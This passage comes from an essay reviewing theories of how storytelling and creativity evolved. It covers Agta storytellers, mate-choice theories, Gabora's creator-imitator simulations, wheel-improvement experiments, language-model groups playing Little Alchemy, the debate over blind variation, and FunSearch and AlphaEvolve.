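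The results for individuals are more persuasive. When 291 adults each named up to five people they would most like to live with, the odds of being chosen were about twice as high for skilled storytellers as for less skilled ones, after allowing for kinship, age and other reputations. The effect was about as large as that of being a close relative, while a reputation for fishing raised the odds by only 50%. Skilled storytellers also received more rice in the game and had 0.53 more living children on average (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.96).

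These advantages could explain why anybody tells stories. If stories benefit a whole camp, people who only listen benefit without the effort, and selection should favour them over the tellers unless the tellers are rewarded, as they seem to be among the Agta. But these advantages may not result from storytelling. The elders said that they normally told these stories to children as well as to one another, so people with more children may get more practice. A well-liked person might also receive votes both as a storyteller and as a neighbour. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are largely correlational. They suggest following camps as good storytellers arrive and leave, or telling people a story about cooperation and then measuring how much they share.

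### Poets, carvers and mates

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks creative people benefited mainly by attracting mates. In *The Mating Mind* (2000) he compares art to a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Inventing one good story after another takes intelligence and effort, so a potential partner could treat it as evidence of both. The teller would gain more or better mates, and those mates would benefit by having abler children.

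Nettle and Clegg (2006) tested this with British adults, including poets and visual artists. Scientific American's *Creativity Linked to Sexual Success and Schizophrenia* reports that they recruited 425 people through a small-town newsletter and mailing lists for creative people. They asked participants about their art, their sexual partners and their schizotypy, a group of traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia. Two components of schizotypy were associated with greater mating success, and creative activity accounted for the link in one of them. Nettle and Clegg justified using a modern population by pointing out that taller and better-looking people still have more partners, so mate choice still has an effect. But selection depends on how many children people have, and contraception has largely broken the link between number of partners and number of children. Artists may also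 meet more potential partners or be more willing to report the partners they have had.

Other results are mixed. *The sexual selection of creativity* describes a study in which more musical people were less interested in casual sex, while other studies found that poets and painters had more partners. Miller's theory is consistent with both findings, because creativity might attract either several short-term partners or one long-term partner. This flexibility also makes the theory harder to refute. A study of more than 10,000 twins found no significant link between musical ability and mating success. Men with greater musical achievements had slightly more children, but the correlation was only 0.09, so musical achievement accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

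*Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success* (Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effect in a society with high birth rates. The researchers interviewed 231 Asmat and Kamoro men in Papua, where woodcarving brings prestige and any man can learn it. The 101 carvers had 4.45 children on average and the other men had 3.64. After adjusting for age, the difference was 0.62 children. It disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for conscientiousness, coordination and how many uses for a stone a man could think of in 30 seconds. Even when they adjusted only for age, the difference was no longer statistically significant once they took into account that men's number of children levels off after about 40.

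Hard-working, inventive men may do well both as carvers and as fathers, without carving itself helping them as fathers. Or learning to carve may make men more hard-working and inventive, and so help them indirectly. Sorokowski and colleagues can't distinguish between these possibilities with a single survey. They also relied on men's descriptions of themselves as carvers and did not judge the carvings.

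None of these artists was primarily a storyteller, and the Agta results fit Miller's theory poorly. A courtship display should be strongest among young adults looking for partners, but older Agta had better reputations as storytellers. Having good stories to tell may depend more on age than on wanting a mate.

### Social rivals and borrowed pleasures

Flinn (2021), in *The Creative Neurons*, also explains imagination by competition, but not only for mates. As early humans became better at dealing with predators and finding food, other people became their main rivals. Anybody who could imagine how a quarrel or a marriage would turn out could choose a better move, and rivals then needed better imaginations to keep up. Flinn calls this cycle runaway social selection. It predicts that people will be especially good at imagining other people's motives and reactions. The theory would explain why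 imagination kept growing, but Flinn presents no new data. He also counts helpful behaviour as a way of competing, so evidence of cooperation can't easily count against the theory.

Fiction comes late in Flinn's account, as one of several things that social cleverness made possible. His view is close to that of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks the arts are largely by-products and compares them to cheesecake. Our ancestors benefited from liking fat and sugar, which were scarce, and cheesecake appeals to those tastes although they didn't evolve for it. On this view, stories similarly combine things people evolved to care about, such as sex, status and danger. Audiences would gain pleasure and tellers might gain attention, but neither would have more children as a result. Pinker still sees possible uses for fiction, and in *How the Mind Works* (1997) he suggests that people might learn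 from plots as chess players learn from famous games. But a by-product can be useful, so fiction's usefulness alone doesn't show that selection produced it.

Dubourg and Baumard (2022), in *Why imaginary worlds?*, offer a more specific explanation of this kind for stories such as *The Lord of the Rings*. In an interview with ENS, a Paris university, Dubourg defines imaginary worlds by their geography and by how much they matter compared with the plot and characters. He and Baumard argue that humans and other animals evolved to enjoy exploring because it led them to new food and territory. In their view, a map of Middle-earth stimulates the same curiosity, so modern authors benefit from a preference that evolved because exploring real places helped our ancestors.

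This theory predicts that young people, who explore more, should like imaginary worlds more than older people do. Studies of books and films have found that this taste declines with age, but all their participants were adults. Critics point out that pre-school children, who are keen explorers, prefer stories set in the real world. These children may need to learn how ordinary places work before they can enjoy imaginary ones.

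### Inferring the past from the present

Wiessner says of her own research, "We can't tell about the past from the Bushmen." The Ju/'hoansi tell stories about trucks, the Agta trade for rice and sometimes work for wages, and the carvers of Papua sell some of their work to tourists. Scalise Sugiyama accepts that living foragers, unlike ancient ones, also have metal and dogs and live on poorer land. She still finds them informative because they live in small groups, depend on wild food and largely lack modern medicine. Those similarities are a good reason to think that ancient people also needed to know about owls and waterholes, but a weaker reason to think that ancient storytellers had more children, since family size depends on disease, trade and many other things that have changed.

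Even a perfect study of living people could not show why storytelling first spread. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any of them flew, and stories might likewise have begun as entertainment and only later helped people cooperate. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues therefore warn against judging a behaviour's original value by its effects today. For example, *Stories in Action* describes a Brazilian study in which Eliana La Ferrara and her colleagues compared areas that received the main television network's soap operas at different times. Most of the women in these programmes had one child or none, and birth rates fell by about 7% where the programmes became available. This is better evidence than the Agta study that stories can change behaviour, but storytelling clearly did not evolve to make families smaller.

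Selection can favour a talent only if children inherit some of it, and Smith and colleagues did not test whether storytelling skill is inherited. The Agta storytellers' extra half a child would be an advantage of 5% even if people averaged ten living children. By Haldane's calculation of how fast useful genes spread, a gene with an advantage that large would become nearly universal in roughly 20,000 years. If Agta storytellers had inherited their talent and always benefited this much from it, almost everybody should be good at storytelling by now. Yet Smith and colleagues found many poor storytellers and few good ones. Perhaps people learn the skill more than they inherit it, or the advantage is recent, or it goes only to those who are better than their neighbours.

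People everywhere tell stories, and children start doing so without being taught, but this does not settle the matter either, since a liking for sweet food is universal too. Signs of design, meaning features of storytelling that one theory explains and the others don't, would be more useful. The grandmother who pretends to forget a place name is a small example, because pausing to test the children makes more sense for a teacher than for somebody trying to entertain them or find a mate.

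### Stories about tomorrow

Most of these theories would apply equally well to stories about the past. A good story about last year's hunt can teach, entertain or impress a potential partner just as well as one about next year's. Imaginary worlds can be set in the future, long ago or outside history.

Flinn's theory best explains why people would imagine the future, since it is useful to anticipate a rival's next move and the last one is already known. It explains less well why they would tell others what they imagine, because somebody who has worked out how to win a dispute has good reason to keep the plan from everyone but allies. Practice for dangers also concerns the future, but a true story about a past encounter with a leopard provides that practice, probably more reliably than an invented one.

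Coordination gives people a stronger reason to speak. The woman planning to drive deer up the gully needs her brother to know where to wait, and each must be confident that the other knows the plan. Describing tomorrow's hunt to him achieves both. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to general rules about sharing and equality, but they tested it with stories about animals, the sun and the moon, which provide no direct evidence about plans. Wiessner's figures for stories may also include little planning. She counted talk about getting food, which came mostly by day, as economic, and she included only conversations among at least five people, which would have excluded a hunter and her brother. Counting how often the Ju/'hoansi talked about events that had not happened, by day and by night, would be a useful start.

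Stories about the past can still make people think ahead. Scalise Sugiyama quotes a description of Dena audiences in Alaska who called out guesses about what would happen next. In Mohave myths, the characters discuss what they are going to do and argue about whether to do it, and then the narrator recounts them doing it.

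## Creators, imitators and future-minded people in one group

Few Agta tell stories well, but everyone can listen to those who do. Similarly, one person can design a fish trap that the whole camp then copies. Gabora argues that a group therefore does best when inventing and copying are in balance. She extends this argument by proposing that groups came to include some people who dwell on the past, some who attend to the present and some who think about the future. In her view, this division prepared the way for science fiction.

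### Why a group needs both

A group benefits from both invention and imitation, because without invention there is nothing new to copy, and without imitation people have to solve problems that others have already solved. In *How Does Culture Evolve?*, Gabora (2024) describes EVOC, a simulation in which she varied how often agents invented instead of copying. Without any invention, nothing changed. With even a little, all the agents eventually found the best available actions, but slowly. The group did best when agents invented about half the time.

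That figure depends on the task. In EVOC's predecessor, the best mix was two inventions for every imitation, but with a harder scoring rule it was far fewer inventions than imitations. The simulations support having both, but can't show how much of each a real society needs.

Copying also reduces variety, especially when everyone copies the same person. In one comparison, agents without a leader were performing eight different actions after 20 rounds, and 41% of them were performing the most popular one. When every agent could see and copy a single leader, only five actions remained, and 84% of agents were performing the most popular one. With five leaders, agents were performing nine actions, and 31% were performing the most popular one.

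### Three experiments with creators and imitators

People differ in how inventive they are. To test whether such differences could help a group, Gabora and Tseng (2017), in *The Social Benefits of Balancing Creativity and Imitation*, made each of 1,024 EVOC agents either a creator or an imitator for a whole run. Imitators only copied, while creators invented with a certain probability and otherwise copied. If half the agents are creators and they invent half the time, about 256 agents invent in each round and the other 768 copy. Gabora and Tseng varied the proportion of creators and how often they invented, and measured how quickly the average score reached a high threshold.

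When creators invented in every round, the group improved fastest with 38% creators. Groups with more creators did better if those creators invented less often. Leijnen and Gabora (2009), in *How creative should creators be to optimize the evolution of ideas?*, had found a similar trade-off in a preliminary study. If creators invented more than half the time, the average score began to fall once they exceeded about 30% of the group. If they invented less often, more creators were always better. Variety rose with the share of creators in either case, so the mix that gives the best average does not give the most ideas.

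Gabora and Tseng explain that creators spend time on unproven ideas when they could be spreading proven ones. Creators lose a lot this way under the simulation's rules, because an agent can't invent and copy in the same round, and copying is never a mistake. Agents know how good a neighbour's action is before they adopt it. Real people often copy badly or copy the wrong person, so they might need more inventors. EVOC agents also copy a neighbour's whole action or none of it, so they can't combine one neighbour's arm movements with another's leg movements. This rules out a very common way of inventing things.

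(The published scoring rule also can't be the one behind the result. It gives an agent ten points just for keeping its head still, so a motionless group would pass the threshold of nine before anyone had invented anything. A second measure, which compared each group with one where everybody always invented, did show much the same pattern.)

In the second experiment, each agent began with a 0.5 probability of inventing, and after every round the program multiplied this by the agent's score divided by the group's average. At that rate, an agent that stays 10% above average will invent every time after eight rounds, since 0.5 × 1.1⁸ is more than 1, while one that stays 10% below average will invent less than a tenth of the time after 16 rounds. The agents split into two groups, one that almost always invented and one that almost always copied. The average score rose faster than in a society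 without the adjustment, but the lead disappeared once everyone had found the best postures.

Gabora and Tseng call this social regulation, because praise and criticism might have the same effect on people. They describe it as letting successful creators create more. But the program adjusts inventiveness using only the quality of an agent's current action, so an agent that has just copied an excellent action also becomes more inventive. And because the multiplication compounds small differences, a split into creators and imitators is close to inevitable. A useful comparison would be a society with the same numbers of creators and imitators, chosen at random. If that society did equally well, the benefit would come from the division itself and not from choosing the right creators.

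The third experiment repeated the second with chaining, so that agents could string postures into actions of any length. This time the self-adjusting society's lead kept growing until the end of the run. Gabora and Tseng conclude that dedicated creators stay useful only where there is always something better to find. That is plausible, but as in the earlier chaining experiments, the scoring guarantees that there is something better. They acknowledge that this is a simple way to make improvement always possible.

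Evidence from real groups is limited. Gabora and Tseng cite a study of 155 Spanish ceramic tile companies, which found preliminary signs that too much creativity hinders the spread of valuable designs. They also suggest that the large differences in creativity between people are evidence of social regulation. But such differences could have many causes, including upbringing and chance.

### From creativity to time

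Gabora (2018) builds on these experiments in *Evolution of the science fiction writer's capacity to imagine the future*. She starts from her two evolutionary steps, chaining and contextual focus, which would give everyone some ability to tell stories. These steps don't explain why some people are much keener on storytelling than others, or why anybody writes science fiction, so she thinks something else must have happened.

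Her next premise, based on EVOC, is that groups benefit from a balance of creators and imitators. From this she infers that selection between groups may have preserved and perhaps increased differences in creativity. She then argues that a balance between people focused on the past, the present and the future should bring similar benefits. People focused on the present notice predators, food, illness and changes in the weather. Those focused on the past provide continuity and keep the group from repeating its mistakes, while those focused on the future help it prepare and set long-term goals. She concedes that such a group might argue more but thinks it would do better overall.

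She concludes that these differences grew over time, in the same period as the division between creators and imitators. She places both after 100,000 years ago and well before the second century AD, when the first works that might count as science fiction appeared. (She doesn't name one, but the usual candidate is Lucian's *A True Story*, in which travellers sail to the Moon.) She suggests that most people remained focused on the present, but some are drawn to the past, including historians and archaeologists, and others to the future, including inventors, futurists and science fiction writers.

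### How far the analogy goes

Gabora calls the account "at this point speculative" and leaves simulating it to future work. The current version of EVOC could not test it because its agents cannot form expectations. A suitable version might change what counts as a good action as the simulation runs. Agents that remembered old requirements would be useful if those requirements returned from time to time, and agents that watched for warning signs would be useful if a sign came before each change. The group might then do best with some agents of each kind, or with agents that all did a little of both.

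We have reason to expect the second result. In EVOC, specialising makes sense because an agent that invents gives up a turn it could have spent copying. Remembering and imagining the future don't compete in the same way, since the woman planning a deer hunt needed her memories to do it. Someone who neglected the past would probably be bad at predicting the future. Gabora can reply that she is describing what people habitually think about, not what they are capable of. She says herself that future-minded people treat the past and present as seeds for speculation. But if everyone can do both, it is less clear why a group would need specialists.

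A benefit to the group also wouldn't explain how the division spread, because planners face the same problem as storytellers. If one woman persuades her camp to dry fish for a lean season, everyone eats the fish, including those who didn't help. Competition between groups can outweigh this disadvantage, but only if groups differ enough in how many planners they have and don't mix too much. EVOC can't show whether that happened, because its agents don't reproduce or belong to competing groups.

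Gabora's argument could work without selection between groups. Planning may benefit a person most when few others do it. In a camp full of people watching for leopards, one more watcher adds little, while the only person with a store of dried fish has something everybody wants. Selection among individuals would then keep some planners in every camp. The camp might also reward them, as the Agta seem to reward good storytellers.

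A better reply comes from her own second experiment, in which the agents all started out the same and became creators or imitators through feedback. People might likewise become planners because their early plans worked and others began to ask their advice, in which case no inherited tendency to think about the future would have to spread. But then selection would only have needed to make people flexible. Each group would produce the division itself, and there would be no particular reason to date it to the last 100,000 years.

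The argument is weaker still when extended to science fiction. Planners help a group only if they are right often enough, and much science fiction doesn't try to predict the future accurately. Gabora credits its writers with an often "uncanny" ability to foresee technology, but she doesn't compare their successes with their failures. Thousands of stories about the future will include some good guesses even if their writers have no special foresight. People may also enjoy stories of distant worlds for reasons unrelated to planning, such as the curiosity that Dubourg and Baumard describe.

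### A wheel that nobody had to understand

Gabora counts inventors among the future-minded. But some researchers doubt that good technology requires much foresight. They think people make many small changes, often without knowing why they work, and later generations keep the ones that help. A bow could become very good this way without any bowmaker understanding it.

Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested this idea in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Each of its four spokes carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub, which made it easier to spin, and on its balance, since an off-centre wheel can get a better start. The researchers arranged French students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster and could see the previous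 student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

The wheel's average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth; the maximum was about 154. The students' understanding of the wheel did not improve. When they were then shown ten pairs of wheels and asked which of each pair would be faster, the first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5.

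In 14 more chains, students could also pass on a written theory, which made little difference to the speed. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Those whose theory covered one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels. An explanation can therefore limit exploration, so more reasoning does not always help.

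The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues thought the quiz was flawed. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they noticed that its third answer, "no difference", was never correct. Students who expected it to be right about a third of the time would have lost marks however much they had learned. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment with longer quizzes that left out that answer, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. They conclude that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave, helps people to learn from others' technology and improve it.

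Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Quiz scores again had no clear connection with wheel speed, even with the misleading answer removed from the quiz. But people who built faster wheels also wrote better theories, and the theories improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues argue that the quiz tested the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them.

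The 2019 finding that understanding stayed the same now looks doubtful. The broader claim still stands, because neither later experiment shows that understanding caused the improvement. People who inherit better wheels may learn more from them. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex adds that explanations based on technical reasoning neglect how much time and energy people would need to acquire skills without learning from others. Reasoning may also make copying more reliable. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes an alternative to blind copying, in which people use reasoning to reconstruct a good solution.

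The wheel experiment has limited bearing on the claim that invention needs foresight. It shows that a chain of people who each look one step ahead can reach a design that none of them foresaw. But the students did look that one step ahead. They knew what they wanted, and from the start they tried sensible arrangements more often than chance would predict. The researchers had also supplied the wheel, the movable weights and a measure of success, and Högberg and colleagues point out that an experiment with no room for invention can't test it.

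Foresight probably matters more for things that are useless until they are finished. Half a snare catches nothing, so people can't invent the snare by keeping each change that catches more animals. Someone has to imagine an animal caught in it first, or find a use for a loop of cord some other way. If Gabora's future-minded people gave their groups an advantage, it more likely came from inventing things like snares than from gradually improving a bow.

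### Groups of language models

Language models can stand in for people in experiments of this kind. Unlike EVOC's agents, they start with some information about the world. Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, had them play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine elements to make new ones, such as steam from fire and water. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, according to *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025). A player who picks from all the pairs at random would succeed about once in 75 attempts.

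The main model was GPT-3.5, a very old OpenAI model. When it had to make a particular item in one step, it succeeded about 90% of the time, but this fell to about 50% when random strings of letters replaced the items' names, so it was using what it knew about the items. But when Nisioti and colleagues told it only to discover as much as it could, it did no better than a program that chose pairs at random.

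They then put copies of the model in groups of six. In some groups, every agent could see what all the others had tried. In others, the agents worked in pairs and occasionally visited another pair. Earlier experiments with people had found that partly separated groups do better, and the structure of the game may explain why. Making wool requires both scissors and sheep, which players can reach by different paths. If everybody sees everything, they may all follow the first path that works and miss the other item.

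On their own, the language models were slow to use one another's discoveries, and the two kinds of group did about equally well. Visiting pairs did better only after Nisioti and colleagues made copying perfect, by giving each new item to all the agents in contact with its discoverer. The result is therefore good evidence about how the game rewards separation, but weaker evidence about how language models learn from one another. The researchers also did not check whether the model had memorised solutions to the game, which is popular online.

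Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, asked what agents should share, as well as with whom. They used the same game, but most of their agents chose combinations with a formula rather than a language model. The formula favours items likely to lead to many others, and it predicts human players' choices well. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, wrote short programs that determined which discoveries to pass to which agents. A simulation scored each program, and the model then revised the better ones or tried something different.

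A group of ten agents found 37% more elements with the best program than with the best of five standard arrangements. The successful programs tended to pass on recent discoveries, especially to agents that already had both ingredients. One also passed on failures so that other agents would not repeat them. To find out what made the difference, Colas and colleagues kept the timing and the partners the same but chose the shared information at random. The average for groups using the top programs then fell from 88 elements to 67, about as many as agents that shared nothing found.

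The programs also worked with agents they had not been designed for. Groups of Gemini agents found 16% more elements using the programs than using the standard arrangements, so newer language models can benefit from one another's discoveries if they receive the right ones. But the programs could see everything each agent knew, which no human organiser can do, and Colas and colleagues have not tested the programs on people.

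Neither study divided its agents into creators and imitators. Three of the five best programs in the 2026 study did divide agents by subject, into specialised groups that explored different branches of the game, and some of these programs later had the groups exchange discoveries. Gabora and Tseng thought something similar might happen in real societies, where a person can be inventive at one task and copy other people on the rest.

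## Whether creative thinking itself works by variation and selection

The groups in these simulations improve because their members try many things and keep what works. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that a single mind is creative in much the same way, producing ideas without knowing which are good, testing them and keeping the ones that pass. He called this blind variation and selective retention.

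Campbell's claim is different from the claim that human creativity evolved. Natural selection could have produced a mind that gets its ideas in some other way, just as it produced a heart that pumps blood without trial and error. If Campbell was right, a machine that never evolved could be creative by the same process. Gabora accepts that creativity evolved and that ideas evolve as a person thinks, but has long denied that ideas evolve by anything like natural selection.

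### What makes an idea blind

Variation can be blind and still systematic, as when somebody tries every number on a three-digit lock, from 000 to 999, without knowing which one will open it. According to *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022), Campbell gave examples of blindness but never defined it exactly. He also avoided any appeal to Darwin, and the philosopher Alexander Bain had published a theory of this kind in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin bought Bain's book on a family friend's recommendation but never read it.

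Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, has been the theory's main defender since the 1980s. For years he called it Darwinian and treated blind ideas as random ones, and he now thinks he was wrong on both points. His later version describes an idea with three numbers between 0 and 1, all from the point of view of the person who has it. The probability that the idea comes to mind straight away is *p*. Its usefulness, once the person has tried it, is *u*. How much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand is *v*. From these he calculates two scores:

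creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

sightedness = *p* × *u* × *v*

A fully sighted idea comes to mind at once because the person already knows it will work. A highly creative idea takes longer to come to mind, and is both useful and surprising.

Suppose a woman needs to keep deer meat from rotting. Her people normally dry it in the sun, but it has rained for days. After a while she thinks of hanging the meat in the smoke above the fire, and has a hunch that this might work. The table gives her idea the values that Simonton uses for an educated guess in *Scientific Creativity* (2021), and compares it with two other cases.

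| Idea | *p* | *u* | *v* | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry the meat in the sun, as usual | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.729 |
| Smoke it, on a hunch | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Smoke it, after working out why it should succeed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.064 | 0.144 |

In the last row, she has reasoned that damp makes meat rot and that the air above a fire is dry, so she is nearly sure her idea will work before she tries it. The idea is as new to her as the hunch and keeps the meat as well, but its creativity score is only a fifth as high.

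Simonton concludes from his formula that highly creative ideas must be largely blind, but the formula guarantees this because it multiplies by 1 − *v*. If creativity required only novelty and value, as in the standard definition, smoking the meat would score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 however much the woman knew in advance. So the formula shows what follows if a creative idea has to surprise its producer, not how people actually get their ideas. Simonton admits that his theory can now look like a tautology. He defends *v* by arguing that without it we couldn't tell a lucky guess from expertise, since both come to mind quickly and work. That is a good reason to record what people knew, but a weaker one for giving a lower creativity score to an inventor who had thought the problem through.

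The sightedness score is also flawed, because it gives little credit for knowledge that keeps a bad idea from coming to mind. A modern chemist would never think of explaining a fire by phlogiston, a substance that early chemists believed burning things gave off. Both *p* and *u* are close to zero in this case, so the chemist's sightedness is too. Simonton classifies such cases separately, as implicit expertise, and measures blindness by *v* alone.

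The idea that blindness comes in degrees survives these objections. When James Watson was fitting together models of the four bases of DNA, he knew that one of four possible pairings had to work, so he was guessing from a very short list, with *v* about a quarter for each pairing. He could have shortened the list further with Chargaff's rules, which describe the proportions in which the bases occur, but he didn't use them.

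### Steering towards an imagined result

Dietrich and Haider (2017), in *A Neurocognitive Framework for Human Creative Thought*, propose that the brain makes informed guesses about unsolved problems by predicting results. They base this idea on how the brain controls movement. When you reach for a cup, signals from your hand travel too slowly to guide it smoothly, so your brain predicts what the movement will feel like, compares the prediction with the goal and corrects the movement as it unfolds.

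With a cup, the goal is visible, but for a new problem the brain has to make up a provisional goal, a rough idea of what a solution might be like. This goal makes some ideas more likely to come to mind and lets the brain test them before anyone builds anything. The woman with the deer meat might imagine it surrounded by warm, dry air. She doesn't know how to achieve that, but she can now ignore anything cold or wet, and a fire is an obvious place to look. She can also reject, without trying it, the idea of hanging the meat so low that it burns. Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, compares such a goal to a flare fired over dark country, which may reveal a mountain range in time for the traveller to choose another direction.

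An imagined goal also lets people keep things that are useless for now. Half an arch falls down, so it is as useless as half a snare. A builder who pictures the finished arch puts up a wooden frame, lays the stones over it and removes the frame when the last stone is in place. Dietrich argues that biological evolution can't do this, because every intermediate form has to survive. In *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity* (2016), Gabora and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman object that useless and even harmful variants can persist in small populations. They are right that not every change has to bring an immediate benefit, but such variants persist by luck and not, like the builder's frame, because someone knows what they are for.

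There is good evidence that knowledge steers people's guesses, since experts facing a new problem make better first attempts than novices. The rest of the account is more tentative. Dietrich and Haider present it as a framework to guide future experiments. Movement is also a much easier case than creative thinking, because the target already exists. They say little about where good provisional goals come from. If the brain finds those by trial and error too, some of the blindness remains, in the choice of goals rather than the choice of ideas. A bad goal can also mislead people, as the incomplete theories did in the wheel experiment.

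Dietrich still regards creative thinking as variation and selection, with some foresight added. His main evidence is that much creative work is wasted. False theories, unsold paintings and useless gadgets are what we would expect if people have to try things to find out whether they work.

### One unfinished idea

Gabora thinks foresight counts against the theory. Gabora and Kauffman distinguish Darwinian selection from the everyday kind, in which you have three ideas and choose the best. For Darwinian selection you would need about 30 ideas, ten each of types A, B and C. You would test them all, and the better ones would produce more new ideas, so the next generation might contain 15 of type A, five of type B and ten of type C. After several generations only type A would remain. As Gabora and Kauffman say, nobody prefers an idea because most of their other ideas resemble it.

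They add that selection explains less the better the initial guesses are. If someone's first idea is usually right, their success comes mostly from how they produce ideas, and rejecting the occasional bad one adds little. In *The Beer Can Theory of Creativity*, Gabora gives the example of fixing a dripping tap. People consider a few possibilities, choose them sensibly and explore them well, rather than combining the tap with every concept they have, from hot dogs to postmodern philosophy.

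Gabora calls her alternative to variation and selection "honing". It begins when something feels incomplete or doesn't make sense. According to *Honing Theory* (Gabora, 2016), this uncertainty is arousing, and the person keeps reconsidering the matter from new angles until it has changed enough for the arousal to fade. The person's wider understanding of the world changes along with the idea. There may be only one idea throughout, which starts vague and becomes definite. *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process* (2013) argues that selectionists mistake the many forms one unfinished idea could take for a collection of separate ideas that already exist.

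In *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, Gabora (2011) illustrates her point with an imagined account of the invention of the beanbag chair. A designer gets stuck trying to invent a chair for lounging and goes home, where he throws beanbags to his baby. The next day he looks at the same drawing and realises that if a small beanbag fits itself to a hand, a big one could fit itself to a whole body. He gets the idea by seeing an old drawing differently after playing with the beanbags, rather than by choosing the best of many drawings.

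Picasso's *Guernica* has become the main test case because 45 numbered and dated sketches for it survive. Simonton separated them into 79 images of single figures and asked people to arrange these in order of progress towards the finished painting. Their orderings agreed closely and suggested that Picasso had often moved away from the final version and back again. In one sketch, for example, a mother carries her dead child up a ladder, which she does not do in the painting. Simonton took the false starts as a sign that Picasso was working blind.

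Gabora replies that Picasso's thinking may have advanced even when a sketch looked less like the finished painting than an earlier one did. Drawing the ladder, for example, could have taught him something he needed for the next sketch. She also argues that each sketch changed what he wanted from the next, so he never had a fixed standard for selecting among them. Simonton points out that Picasso could still return to the old sketches. Gabora answers that he would then have seen them differently.

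Simonton's argument is stronger in this last exchange. An artist with ten sketches can judge them all by the standard he has that day, whatever he was hoping for when he drew each one. But this does not show that he made them blindly, and Gabora explains the ladder as well as Simonton does.

The selectionists' broader answer has been to give up the comparison with Darwin. Simonton no longer needs random ideas, populations or inheritance. He claims only that people can't fully know the value of a creative idea until they test it, and that they may test ideas one after another. Most of Gabora's objections don't apply to this version. Honing even seems to be an example of it, since reconsidering an idea can make it worse, and she says herself that people try one thing, see that it isn't right and try something else. Her reply is that without Darwin the theory adds little to older ones in which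 people generate ideas and then explore them. That seems fair. (Simonton has been no more generous to honing, which he once described as suited to routine problems and to polishing a solution somebody has already found. Gabora says that this bears no resemblance to her theory.)

Simonton and Gabora still disagree about whether people mostly drop whole ideas or mostly transform one. In *How Creative Ideas Take Shape* (2015), Gabora reports that judges who did not know the theories found people's responses more consistent with honing than with structure mapping, a theory of analogy in which the mind searches memory for a matching case and then lines up the two. The result supports the idea that thoughts can be half-formed, but the study didn't compare honing with Simonton's theory. A better test would follow people through a creative task and count how often they start over. That number probably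 differs between tasks such as cracking a safe and writing a poem.

### Programs that breed programs

Computers can discover things by variation and selection. In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, in which a language model supplies the variation. The software takes a few of the best programs found so far and prompts the model to write a better one. It runs the new program, scores the result and stores the program if it works. The highest-scoring programs are the most likely to serve as examples in the next prompt, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times.

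One of FunSearch's successes concerned a problem that resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The full pack has 81 cards, and at most 20 can lie on the table without containing a set. Mathematicians want to know the corresponding number for cards with more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496. FunSearch found one with 512. Its language model wrote rules for ranking the cards, and a program written by people went down the ranking and added every card that did not complete a set.

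AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses stronger models and can alter whole programs instead of a single short function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method and 49 for a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Saving one multiplication matters because a computer can split a large grid into smaller ones and repeat the saving at every level. In 2026, Colas and colleagues used the same kind of search to evolve their programs for sharing discoveries among agents.

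These systems fit the selectionist description better than Picasso does. They have a population of separate candidates, all judged by the same fixed test, and the successful ones leave more descendants. But they don't meet Gabora and Kauffman's requirement that variation be close to random, because a language model trained on a lot of code suggests changes that a competent programmer might try. By Gabora and Kauffman's reasoning, selection might then contribute very little. AlphaEvolve's developers tested this by always giving the model the same starting program instead of the best ones so far. The results got worse without selection, so it was contributing something.

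Better guesses reduce the number of trials needed. FunSearch needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands. The two systems differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but Dietrich would expect this result from a search with more foresight. That foresight comes partly from the language model's training and partly from people, who choose a problem worth solving, decide what counts as a better answer and often write the part of the program that stays fixed. The system doesn't need to imagine a finished solution, because the score shows whether it is getting closer.

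### Searching without a goal

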